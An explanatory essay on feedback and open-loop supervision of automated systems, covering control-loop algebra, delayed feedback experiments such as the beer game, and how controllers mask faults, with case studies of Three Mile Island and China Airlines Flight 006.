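# Feedback and the open-loop problem in human supervision of automated systems

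## What does it mean to supervise a system open-loop?

A person supervising an automated system sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, and plant operators do it with the controllers that hold a chemical process at temperature. The machine makes the second-to-second adjustments, and the person deals with whatever it can't, which often means a fault nobody planned for. To deal with a fault, the person first has to find out that it has happened.

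Feedback is information about a system's state or response that returns to whoever is controlling or supervising it. People work closed-loop when they act, observe the result, and adjust their next action according to how far the result was from the goal. They work open-loop when they act on a plan or an expectation without using feedback on the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and how to design it to suit them, have long worried that automation leaves supervisors working open-loop, and that people usually do this badly.

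### The control loop

Steering a car is the example that Wickens, Gordon and Liu (1997), in *An Introduction to Human Factors Engineering*, use to explain the basic loop. The driver wants the car in the middle of the lane. That desired position is the goal, $i(t)$, where the $t$ is a reminder that it changes with time, because roads bend. The car's actual position is the output, $o(t)$. Looking through the windshield, the driver sees the gap between the two, which engineers call the error:

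$$e(t) = i(t) - o(t)$$

If there is a gap between the car's position and where it should be, the driver turns the wheel, the car moves sideways, and the driver sees the gap shrink and eases off. This loop has a goal, an action, a measured result and a correction, and it repeats throughout the drive. Errors keep arising because the road curves, which moves the goal, or because something pushes the car off course, such as a gust of wind or the driver's own accidental jog of the wheel.

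If the driver shuts both eyes, the measurement is gone. The wheel still turns the car, and a driver who knows the road can steer roughly by working out from memory when the bend is due and how far to turn. The car still has an error, but the driver can't see it, so nothing the driver does depends on it.

Driving open-loop may do no harm on a straight, smooth road on a windless day, since, as Wickens and colleagues point out, a driver with no error to correct need not respond at all. But the driver has no way to tell whether the car is staying on course or drifting toward the ditch.

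### The supervisor's two loops

Give the same car cruise control. The driver sets 100 km/h and lifts a foot off the pedal. A controller compares the car's speed with the set speed and adjusts the throttle, over and over, while the driver glances at the speedometer now and then and changes the setting or brakes when the traffic calls for it. This is supervisory control: a person sets goals and intervenes while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a survey of problems in military command systems, stress that the supervisor interacts with the computer only intermittently. Their diagram of the arrangement, which Thomas Sheridan published in 1992, traces this path:

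supervisor → controls → computer → actuators → task → sensors → computer → displays → supervisor

The computer appears twice because two loops share it. The machine's loop runs from the computer through the actuators (the parts that do the physical work, here the throttle) to the task, and back through the sensors. This loop keeps running whether or not anyone is watching. The supervisor's loop runs from the person through the controls to the computer and back through the displays, and it closes only when the person looks at them.

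In the diagram, the supervisor is connected to the task only through the computer. A driver also hears the engine and feels the car slow down, but a control room operator or someone flying a drone from another continent has little besides the displays. If the displays go dark or omit the one reading that matters, the sensors still measure and the computer still corrects, so the system as a whole remains closed-loop. The supervisor, however, is now supervising open-loop, issuing commands and assuming that they had the intended effect. This is easy to miss because, as long as the machine's loop works, the results look the same as they would under a well-informed supervisor.

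Control effort is the share of its maximum output that an automatic controller is using. Cruise control might need a fifth of the available throttle to hold 100 km/h on a flat road and nearly all of it to hold that speed while towing a trailer up a steep hill, but the speedometer reads 100 in both cases. A takeover is the moment when a person resumes manual control from automation. With cruise control, that can be as simple as tapping the brake.

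### Two ways of being out of the loop

"Out of the loop" can mean that a supervisor no longer controls the process or that they no longer know its current state. This distinction is central to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which objects to the way developers of AI decision systems use "human in the loop" as a badge of safety. The paper describes a control loop as a path that returns to where it started, with information coming in from the sensors and instructions going back out to the actuators. An information loop is what people mean when they ask a colleague to keep them in the loop. They want to see the news but don't normally expect to act on it.

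Wilson and colleagues read Sheridan's work as describing a control loop that can run without a human, but that engineers can extend to include one. They read Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris's 1995 work on "out-of-the-loop" performance as concerned mainly with an information loop. If they are right, "loop" means different things in two of the field's standard references.

A driver who turns on cruise control leaves the control loop for speed but stays in the information loop as long as the speedometer works and the driver reads it. It is therefore possible to give up control without giving up knowledge. In practice people tend to lose both together, if only because someone who has to act has to look, and Wilson and colleagues accept that control and monitoring are interlinked. This makes it difficult to tell which of the two losses is responsible when automation harms performance in an experiment.

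A supervisor can also keep some control but lack the information to use it. The Patriot air-defense missile is an imperfect example. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer's decision stands unless the operator vetoes it. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left it in automatic, with about 15 seconds for a veto. The radar was known for showing false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby, and operators commonly lost track of which aircraft were where. In March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The operators had a place in the control loop, but a veto is of little use to someone who can't tell a friendly aircraft from a false target in the time allowed. Poor training standards and unclear procedures also contributed, so missing feedback doesn't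 fully explain the shootdowns.

### What comes back, and what the supervisor makes of it

Feedback can carry different kinds of information, and much of the disagreement over whether it helps arises because people have tested different kinds. State feedback describes the present condition of the process or the automation. In a car, the speedometer and the light that shows cruise control is on both provide it. Response feedback shows what the system did as a result of a particular command. For example, when the driver presses a button to raise the set speed to 110, the display changes to 110 and the engine note rises. Performance feedback, which psychologists also call knowledge of results, is a score or report that tells people how well they did. For example, an app might give the driver 82 out of 100 for smoothness at the end of the trip.

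One kind of feedback can't replace another. A driver who sees only the app's score might improve over a few weeks but wouldn't know at the time that the cruise control had switched itself off. A speedometer shows that the car is slowing, but not whether the last button press registered.

How the supervisor uses any of this depends on a mental model, an internal account of how the system works that lets the person predict what it will do. The supervisor also needs situation awareness, which Cummings and colleagues, following Endsley, divide into three levels of perceiving the important cues, comprehending the situation, and projecting what is likely to happen next. A driver on a long hill sees the speedometer needle slip to 93, understands that the engine is already at full power, and expects the speed to keep falling until the crest. A mental model is lasting knowledge of the system, while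 situation awareness concerns the present moment. The engineer who designed the cruise control still has an excellent mental model of it when asleep in the back seat, but has no situation awareness until they wake up.

Situation awareness is also hard to measure. Cummings and colleagues note that people's ratings of their own awareness reflect their judgment more than their awareness. Asking them questions during the task may disrupt it, or change how they behave once they expect the questions. Researchers also dispute how closely awareness tracks performance, so an experiment in which feedback raised awareness does not by itself show that feedback improved control of the system.

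The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how missing state feedback and a wrong mental model can reinforce each other. On March 28, 1979, a pump failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and no indicator in the control room showed that it was still open. The operators also had no instrument for the level of coolant in the reactor core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a separate vessel, and concluded that the core had enough coolant when it was losing coolant through the stuck valve. Several of the steps they then took made matters worse, and part of the core melted.

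Hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in the control room in a very short time, and Cummings and colleagues present the accident as a case of information overload, in which the operators coped by settling on wrong hypotheses and ignoring readings that didn't fit. That description is fair, and it is compatible with saying that the operators were working open-loop on the valve and the coolant level. They relied on expectation about those two things while a large amount of feedback about others competed for their attention. The number of signals reaching a supervisor is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop is closed, because that depends on whether the supervisor gets and uses information about the thing that needs correcting.

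### The claim and its source

David Kaber, Jennifer Riley, Kheng-Wooi Tan and Mica Endsley wrote in 2001 about adaptive automation, in which tasks shift between person and machine as conditions change. They argued that a lack of feedback forces people into open-loop processing, in which human performance is generally poor. They cite the 1992 edition of Christopher Wickens's *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* for this claim. For the benefit of feedback, they also cite a team experiment by Kristin Krahl, Jamie LoVerde and Mark Scerbo in which the feedback was a score. That experiment appeared in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999).

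Wickens's later textbook with Gordon and Liu, which is not the book they cite, treats open-loop control much more favorably, as a remedy for instability. A control loop can become unstable when corrections arrive late and are too strong. The operator overshoots the target, overcorrects, and overshoots on the other side. An operator who already knows how far to move the control can avoid this by moving it exactly that far and leaving it alone. The textbook's examples are a process operator who makes one precise adjustment to the heat control and walks away, a baseball hitter who takes a single quick look at a fast ball and swings, and a computer user who types a long sequence of commands without waiting for the screen. Wickens and colleagues write that such behavior is "typical only of trackers who are highly skilled in their domain", a tracker being anyone whose task is to make a system follow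 a target.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had described much the same contrast among process operators. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make as few adjustments as possible and the output changes smoothly, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target.

So "open-loop" describes both some of the best control that people achieve and a condition in which they supposedly do badly. These uses conflict less when we consider that skilled operators have a well-developed mental model. Wickens and colleagues say open-loop control depends on such a model, which lets the operator know where the target will be and how the system will respond. They add that skilled people still get feedback after they act, such as when a hitter sees where the ball went, and that this helps them learn and keeps the model tuned.

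A supervisor whose displays omit the vital reading may never get that later correction. A fault often changes how the system responds, so a model the supervisor built before the fault may stop predicting the system's behavior just when it is needed. This suggests that people do poorly when missing feedback forces them to act open-loop on a weak or outdated model, which is a narrower and more defensible claim than the one from 2001. The word "generally" goes further than the 1997 textbook would support.

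Supervisors may be especially likely to have such a model. Bainbridge observed that physical skills fade without use, and that the fine judgments of how much to act and when are among the first to go. A formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may therefore be inexperienced when taking over. That operator may make the process oscillate, and may have to wait for feedback where a practiced operator could have acted open-loop. Even with the feedback, the operator will find it hard to tell whether it indicates a fault in the system.

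## Why does acting without feedback, or with late feedback, go wrong?

An open-loop action is only as accurate as the prediction it is based on. Simple algebra shows how large the resulting error will be, how much feedback reduces it, and why late feedback can increase it.

### The size of an open-loop error

Suppose an operator wants to raise the temperature of a chemical process by $r$ degrees by opening a steam valve. The gain of the process is the number of degrees it rises for each percent of valve opening. The operator believes the gain is $\hat{G}$ and therefore opens the valve by $r/\hat{G}$ percent. If the true gain is $G$, and a disturbance changes the temperature by a further $d$ degrees, the shortfall is

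$$e_{\text{open}} = r - \left(G\,\frac{r}{\hat{G}} + d\right) = r\left(1 - \frac{G}{\hat{G}}\right) - d$$

The first term comes from the operator's mistaken belief about the process and grows with the size of the move. The second comes from whatever else happened in the meantime.

An operator wants to raise the temperature by 60 degrees and believes the gain is 2 degrees per percent of valve opening, so she opens the steam valve by 30 percent. But scale in the pipes has cut the gain to 1.7, so the steam adds only 51 degrees, and a cold batch of raw material takes away 3 of those. The temperature rises by 48 degrees, and if the operator never looks at the thermometer, it stays 12 degrees below the target. The wrong gain accounts for 9 degrees of that error and the disturbance for 3.

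Now let the operator, or an automatic controller, watch the temperature and open the valve by an extra $K$ percent for every degree of remaining error. The extra steam adds $GKe$ degrees. Engineers call $L = GK$ the loop gain, and the error that remains once the process settles satisfies $e = e_{\text{open}} - Le$, which gives

$$e = \frac{e_{\text{open}}}{1 + L}$$

With a loop gain of 9, feedback cuts the error from 12 degrees to 1.2. It shrinks the parts caused by the scale and the cold batch by the same factor, without anyone having to discover either cause. This also makes trouble harder to notice for anyone who watches only the temperature. Feedback can't correct errors in its own measurement. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the same loop will leave the process another 4.5 degrees too cold.

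### What delay does

So far, a higher loop gain is always better. Delay changes that. Suppose the operator checks the process at regular intervals and each time removes a fraction $k$ of the error on the display, but the display is $\tau$ steps out of date:

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - k\,e(t-\tau)$$

The equation is the same if the display is current and the valve takes $\tau$ steps to have its effect. The error dies away only if

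$$0 < k < 2\cos\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2\tau+1}\right)$$

At this limit, the error swings back and forth forever, and the swings neither shrink nor grow. To find the limit, we can try $e(t) = z^t$, where $z$ is a complex number of size 1. The equation becomes $z^\tau(1-z) = k$. The limit is the smallest positive $k$ that satisfies this equation, and at that $k$, $z^t$ turns through an angle of $\pi/(2\tau+1)$ at each step.

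The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two and 0.45 with three. Full correction, $k = 1$, therefore works perfectly when the display is current, oscillates without end when it is one step late, and diverges when it is two steps late. Here is what happens when an error of 12 degrees appears at step 0:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
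| No delay | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 12 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Two steps late | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −24 | −24 | −12 | 12 | 36 | 48 |

In the bottom row, the error is gone by step 3. But the display still shows the 12 degrees from step 1, and then the 12 degrees from step 2, so the operator corrects the same error three times when any one of the corrections would have been enough.

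One remedy is to correct less. With a one-step delay, an operator who removes a quarter of the displayed error each time gets errors of 12, 12, 9, 6, 3.75 and so on, which avoids overshoot but is slow. The operator could also make one full correction and wait for its effect to show. People are much better at this than at the third option, which is to keep correcting at full strength while keeping count of the corrections that have not yet taken effect.

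### Move and wait

A remote manipulator is a mechanical arm that copies the movements of a handle some distance away. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between the handle and the arm. Without being told to, most operators made a move, waited to see where the arm had ended up, and then made another.

Each of these moves is open-loop, but the operator closes the loop between them. This works even with a poor model. In the steam valve example, the first move left the process 12 degrees short. If the operator waits for the temperature to settle and then aims for another 12 degrees, still believing the gain is 2, the temperature rises by 10.2 degrees and the error falls to 1.8. A third move reduces it to 0.27. As long as the disturbance holds steady, an operator who is wrong about the gain by 15 percent needs only a couple of extra moves.

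Waiting for late feedback makes a task take longer. In an experiment by Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, people used a remote arm to grasp a small block under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. The two researchers predicted how long the task would take from the time it took without delay, the number of corrective movements, the delay, and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If each correction adds one delay and one reaction time, five corrections at the longest delay add 17 seconds. Ferrell also found that completion time depended on the length of the open-loop movement sequences, so an operator who can safely move further without waiting for feedback finishes sooner.

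People seem to fall naturally into moving and then pausing when feedback is late. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants steered a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, and the researchers had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop them. Designers can also build the strategy into the equipment. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) supplement a vehicle's remote operator with an "act-and-wait" layer to keep the vehicle stable.

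Delays slow people down even when they are too short to wait out deliberately. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people worked on a surgical simulator, and one of the tasks took 18.8 seconds with no delay, 23.3 seconds with a delay of 70 milliseconds and about 28 seconds with 150. Longer delays may also slow people's own actions, in addition to the time spent waiting. In *Impact of delayed response on wearable cognitive assistance*, users of an assistance system did their own part of the task 12 percent more slowly when the system responded 1.65 seconds late, and 26 percent more slowly when it responded 3 seconds late. They stayed slow for at least a few steps after the delay ended.

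### Forgetting what is on its way

Instead of waiting, people can keep count of corrections that haven't taken effect yet. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, tested whether they do this, using a board game in which four players run a beer supply chain. The retailer orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive. Each week, players pay 50 cents for each case in stock and a dollar for each case they owe a customer. They may not discuss their plans. The only disturbance is in customer demand, which rises from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5 and stays there.

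Sterman collected 48 games and analyzed the 11 whose records were accurate enough, covering 44 players. Average team costs were ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information. Stocks and orders rose and fell in waves about 21 weeks long, and the waves grew along the chain. A rise of 4 cases in customer demand led to factory orders that peaked at 32 cases on average.

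A rule with four adjustable numbers reproduced most of the variation in the players' orders:

$$\text{orders} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{orders on the way})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week, much like $k$ above, and $\beta$ is the fraction of undelivered orders that the player takes into account. The rule never lets orders fall below zero. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. Sterman compares undercounting these orders to a hungry diner's ordering another dinner every time the waiter walks past because the first one hasn't come.

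One factory player, on a team called Grizzly, had an $\alpha$ of 0.65 and a $\beta$ of zero. New beer took three weeks to arrive, so this player ordered about two-thirds of the shortage three times before receiving any of it. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later rose to 69. In the simple delay equation, an order that first shows up at the third weekly count is two steps late, and 0.65 is just over the limit of 0.62. The equation is simpler than the game but resembles it closely. The factory player on another team, Suds, faced a distributor whose orders climbed even higher. This player closed 35 percent of the gap each week, counted everything on order, and produced smaller swings than the distributor did.

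In Sterman's simulations, costs were lowest when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1, meaning that the player closes the whole gap every week and counts every undelivered case. Strong corrections are safe under delay if the person making them doesn't repeat corrections that haven't taken effect yet.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer demand. Most drew a large wave, and many blamed the customers for their losses. He calls these explanations "open-loop" because they leave out the players' own influence on events. A driver with both eyes shut is open-loop in a slightly different sense, because he can't see the results of his steering. The players checked their stock every week and acted on it, so they were working closed-loop, but with a mental model that omitted the delay.

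Only the retailer saw what customers bought, but missing information doesn't seem to fully explain the swings in orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone in a similar game how demand was distributed, and orders still swung more widely further up the chain. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* describes a second experiment that is stronger evidence. Each of 49 people, working alone, ran the part of an economy that makes factories and machinery, with no time limit and every variable on the screen. They had to match production capacity to demand, and demand from other industries rose once, from 450 units to 500. The best possible response restored balance in five periods, but only four of the 49 people restored it at all within the game's 36 periods. The average score was 31 times worse than the best possible,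 or about 23 times worse without one extreme case. In 27 of the trials, Sterman found no sign that the player allowed for capacity already on order.

These people had plenty of feedback about the system's state, so missing information can't explain why they failed. Whether delay explains it is less clear. In this economy, building machinery takes machinery, so each order also added to the demand that the player was trying to meet. When Sterman simulated a player with average settings and removed that link, the system settled quickly without oscillating. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied the delay and the strength of such a link separately. People controlled the system worse when their actions added more to the disturbance they were fighting, but he could not show any effect from the length of the delay. I take this to mean that delay causes some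 of the poor control in such tasks, and that people's failure to see the side effects of their own actions causes at least as much.

Practice also helps people cope with delayed feedback. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, had people play the beer game repeatedly and found that they improved significantly, contrary to the view that people lack the mental ability for such tasks. In *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure*, which used a scuba-diving simulator, delays harmed performance, but the harm shrank as people played. What people learn may be partly specific to the length of the delay. In *Delayed Visual Feedback While Learning to Track a Moving Target*, people made more errors the later they saw the results of their movements, but those who had trained with longer delays did better on a later test with a 417-millisecond delay.

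### When the process won't wait

Waiting works for a robot arm because the block stays where it is, but a forest fire spreads while the fire engines are on the road. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied this with a simulation in which the participant plays a fire chief. The screen shows a forest divided into 324 squares, which turn red when they are burning. The participant sends out up to eight fire-fighting units, which report where they are and what they are doing.

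Brehmer and Elg's *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* separates three sources of delay in such a task. Dead time is the time before the system starts to respond to a command. The time constant is the time the response then needs to take effect, such as the drive to the fire. Information delay is the time before the chief hears about the result. All three look alike to the chief at the command post, who gives an order and for a while sees no result.

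Some of these delays are harder to handle than others. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* summarizes Brehmer's earlier experiments, in which participants soon coped with the time constants by sending many units as fast as possible but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. The suggested reason is that participants could watch the units crossing the map but had to infer the other delays.

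Even with the visible delay, people seem to have used a rule of thumb rather than an accurate estimate. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to distant fires that needed four, but also sent 3.2 to nearby fires that needed one. Brehmer and Elg then trained 46 students on 60 fires. After each decision, the program either displayed the word "good" or made the student watch the correct solution. The students' responses did not change measurably over the 60 fires, and they kept sending more units than necessary.

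The right response to delay depends on what the process does in the meantime and how much harm an overshoot does, and a person can't infer either from the delay alone. In the delay equation, too large a correction pushes the error past zero and creates a new problem on the other side. In firefighting, overreacting is reasonable because a surplus engine just stands idle. Small corrections would be the worse mistake, because the fire will be bigger by the time the next correction arrives.

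### When open-loop action is good enough

The formula for the open-loop error also shows when a person can do without feedback. Suppose the steam process has to end up within 2 degrees of its target and nothing disturbs it. The operator must then know the gain to within about 3 percent for a rise of 60 degrees, but only to within 20 percent for a rise of 10 degrees.

Bainbridge describes experienced process operators who make few, well-judged adjustments. They evidently know the gain well enough to make large moves, and they know how long the process takes to respond, so they don't mistake a slow response for a weak one. Without practice, operators first lose their judgment of $G$ and $\tau$ in the equations above, which makes feedback ambiguous. A shortfall of 12 degrees could mean that the gain is 1.7 and the raw material is a little cold, or equally that the gain is still 2 and heat loss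 is lowering the temperature by 12 degrees.

The operator can find out by opening the valve another 10 percent and seeing whether the temperature rises by 17 degrees or 20. But the operator then has to wait for the process to settle again, and has added another action at a bad moment. Bainbridge argues that someone taking over a faulty process needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, whereas an operator who is out of practice makes extra movements to undo the effects of earlier ones.

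Operators sometimes have no time to diagnose a failure before acting. Bainbridge advises automating the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For failures in between, she suggests that operators "buy time" with manual responses practiced so often on a realistic simulator that they no longer have to think about them. Such a response is open-loop by design. It works if the designers anticipated that kind of failure, the operator has practiced recently, and the response leaves the process steady enough for the operator to start reading the instruments.

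## Why does working automation hide trouble from its supervisor?

Operators can't act to gain time until they notice that something is wrong, and automation that works well can delay that moment. In the steam example, feedback reduced the error but didn't reveal the scale in the pipes. In an effect known as masking, a good controller keeps cancelling a fault like that as it grows, so the output looks normal until the controller reaches its limit.

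### How a controller masks a growing fault

Suppose a heater keeps a stream of water at a set temperature. Let $x$ be how many degrees the water is above that temperature, $u$ the extra heating that the controller applies, and $d$ the cooling from a fault, such as a leak that lets in cold water. Both $u$ and $d$ are in degrees, according to how far each would eventually move the temperature by itself. With time $t$ in seconds and a prime standing for a rate of change,

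$$x' = -x + u - d, \qquad u' = -x, \qquad d = 0.1t$$

In the first equation, the temperature moves toward the level that the heating and the fault would together produce. The second describes the controller, which keeps adding heat while the water is too cold, and adds it faster the colder it is. The fault grows by a tenth of a degree per second, and the heater can add at most 10 degrees.

To keep up with the fault, the heating must also rise by 0.1 per second, and the second equation allows that only if $x = -0.1$. So after a few seconds the water settles a tenth of a degree too cold, with $u = 0.1t - 0.1$. The heating reaches its limit of 10 at about 101 seconds. After that the heating stays at 10 while the fault keeps growing, so the temperature begins to fall.

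| Seconds | Fault, $d$ | Heating, $u$ | Deviation, $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 51 | 5.1 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 101 | 10.1 | 10.0 | −0.1 |
| 106 | 10.6 | 10.0 | −0.5 |
| 111 | 11.1 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| 121 | 12.1 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

An alarm set to sound when the water is 1 degree from its target temperature sounds at about 111 seconds. Without a controller, it would have sounded at about 11. The controller keeps the water at the right temperature for an extra 100 seconds, but by the time the alarm sounds, the fault is ten times as large as it was at 11 seconds and there is no heating left to counter it. An alarm on control effort, set to sound when the heater reaches half its maximum, sounds at about 51 seconds, while the other half is still available.

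Watching the thermometer more closely wouldn't help much. The 0.1-degree deviation depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it is, so the reading is the same at 11 seconds as at 101. If the fault stopped growing at 9.9 degrees, the water would return exactly to its set temperature while the heater ran at 99 percent.

Masking also makes a takeover dangerous. Suppose the operator hears the alarm at 111 seconds and switches off the controller to deal with the problem by hand. The extra heating drops to zero, which removes 10 degrees of correction that the operator may not have known about. One second later the water is more than 7 degrees too cold.

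### China Airlines Flight 006

Something similar happened on February 19, 1985, to China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the event from the flight recorder.

In light turbulence, an automatic system pulled the throttles back and then pushed them forward again. Three engines responded, but the outer right one did not, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. Uneven thrust turns and rolls an airplane toward the dead engine. Pilots learn to counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings. It held the plane level by turning the pilots' control wheels to the left.

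| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the first three rows, the wheel corresponds to $u$ and the bank to $x$. The wheel turned further and further while the bank hardly changed. When the autopilot reached the limit of its control, the plane began to roll slowly to the right. It had been flying with its left wing slightly low, so it first passed through level. On the attitude indicator, which shows the plane's pitch and bank, the situation would have appeared to be improving for about 15 seconds.

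The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and within about four seconds the wheel was back at center. The recorder then shows the wheel as much as 59 degrees to the right, the direction the plane was already rolling. The plane rolled all the way over and dived through cloud. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed. The NTSB found no failure and concluded that the pilots were disoriented and unable to believe what the instruments showed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the plane came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Large pieces of the horizontal tail had torn off and two people were seriously injured, but the plane landed safely in San Francisco.

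The crew knew that an engine had failed, but they didn't know how much correction the autopilot was using to hide the effects. The NTSB observed that, apart from the airspeed, only the wheel's growing deflection showed that control was getting worse. The captain didn't have his hands on the wheel, and it wasn't part of his regular instrument scan. A procedure in Boeing's training manual would have dealt with this. After an engine failure, the pilot trims the rudder until the wheel is roughly centered, and only then disengages the autopilot. The pilot thus uses the wheel to gauge control effort and reduces that effort before taking over.

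Masking explains only part of the Flight 006 accident. The masking ended at 10:13:43, and the captain disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds later. The crew had missed an early warning because of the masking, but they still had a late one. For most of those 67 seconds, the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, showed a steepening bank that the captain did not notice. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It was after two in the morning in Taipei, but the NTSB was not persuaded that fatigue had impaired him. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews restarted it and carried on.

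AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* describes a comparable sequence that ended with a plane crashing into the sea in 2021. The autopilot countered uneven engine thrust until it disengaged. Without its correction, the plane rolled left, and the pilot, unaware of what was happening, turned the wheel further left. Investigators blamed the pilots' complacency about the automation, among other things.

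### The fuel leak

In a less serious incident, the crew found the problem in time, but not by noticing what the autopilot was doing. A captain reported it in 1987 to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts from people involved in such incidents. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman quotes the report at length in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989).

The plane had just leveled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who looked after the fuel and engines, was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but saw that the level in tank 3 was dropping. He didn't know why, and told the captain, who sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the plane tended to roll. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming off the wing. By then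 the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

The autopilot had compensated for the lost weight by turning the wheel in full view of three people, but none of them noticed until the fuel gauge gave them a reason to look around. While Norman was writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read about this cue in the report of the original incident. This was only one run, but ignorance is unlikely to explain his oversight. The participants concluded afterward that the wheel's position was not very noticeable.

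### A light that showed a command

At Three Mile Island, a misleading light in the control room led operators to believe that the relief valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had moved.

The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open about a year earlier. While the valve works, a light wired to the command matches the valve's position, so it looks reliable in everyday use. It is wrong only when the valve sticks, which is the failure it was installed to reveal. Anyone who trusts it is still assuming that the valve responds to commands, as they would with no light, but mistakes that assumption for feedback about the valve's response. This can be worse than having no indicator, because someone with no indicator has a reason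 to look for other evidence. The commission found that the operators, relying on the light, did not heed other indications that the valve was open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for over two hours.

The fault at Three Mile Island differs from masking and needs a different remedy. The attitude indicator on Flight 006 and the thermometer in the heater example are accurate, but they give no warning because they measure the quantity that the controller is holding steady. A reading of control effort would provide that warning. At Three Mile Island, no controller was compensating for the valve, and the operators needed a sensor on the valve itself.

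A better light might not have been enough to prevent the damage. The operators also cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the pressurizer level misled them. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the flow. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, but they had also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because of the same misleading level. The warning from that incident never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The commission also faulted the crew's training and procedures.

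### Norman's argument

When accidents like these happen, people often conclude that there is too much automation. Norman argued that the automation gives too little feedback.

Norman asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. For the captain, the flying has become automatic in both cases. If an engine slowly loses power or a wing tank leaks, the autopilot compensates silently. The first officer, Norman suggests, would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and wonder aloud why. The captain has no more control in the second case but learns of the trouble much sooner. Norman concludes that handing over control does not itself cause the problem. As further evidence, he cites a crash that involved no automation, in which a first officer failed to realize that his unresponsive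 captain was incapacitated.

On this view, the autopilots of the 1980s had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. They could handle routine flying but could not deal with every abnormality or give the running commentary that a human colleague gives without being asked. Norman thought designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so. He argued that the problems people blamed on excessive automation often came from automation that was not powerful enough.

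He gives two reasons why designers leave feedback out. One is a lack of sensitivity to the people who will use the equipment. The other, which he considers perfectly natural, is that "The automation itself doesn't need it!" An autopilot already has the measurements it needs to keep the wings level, and once it does that, the designer's job seems finished. Telling the crew how hard the autopilot is working doesn't improve its performance on a normal day. This would be fine if equipment never failed and could deal with every situation, but then no crew would be needed. The crew is there to handle events the designer didn't foresee, and for that it needs information that is useless the rest of the time.

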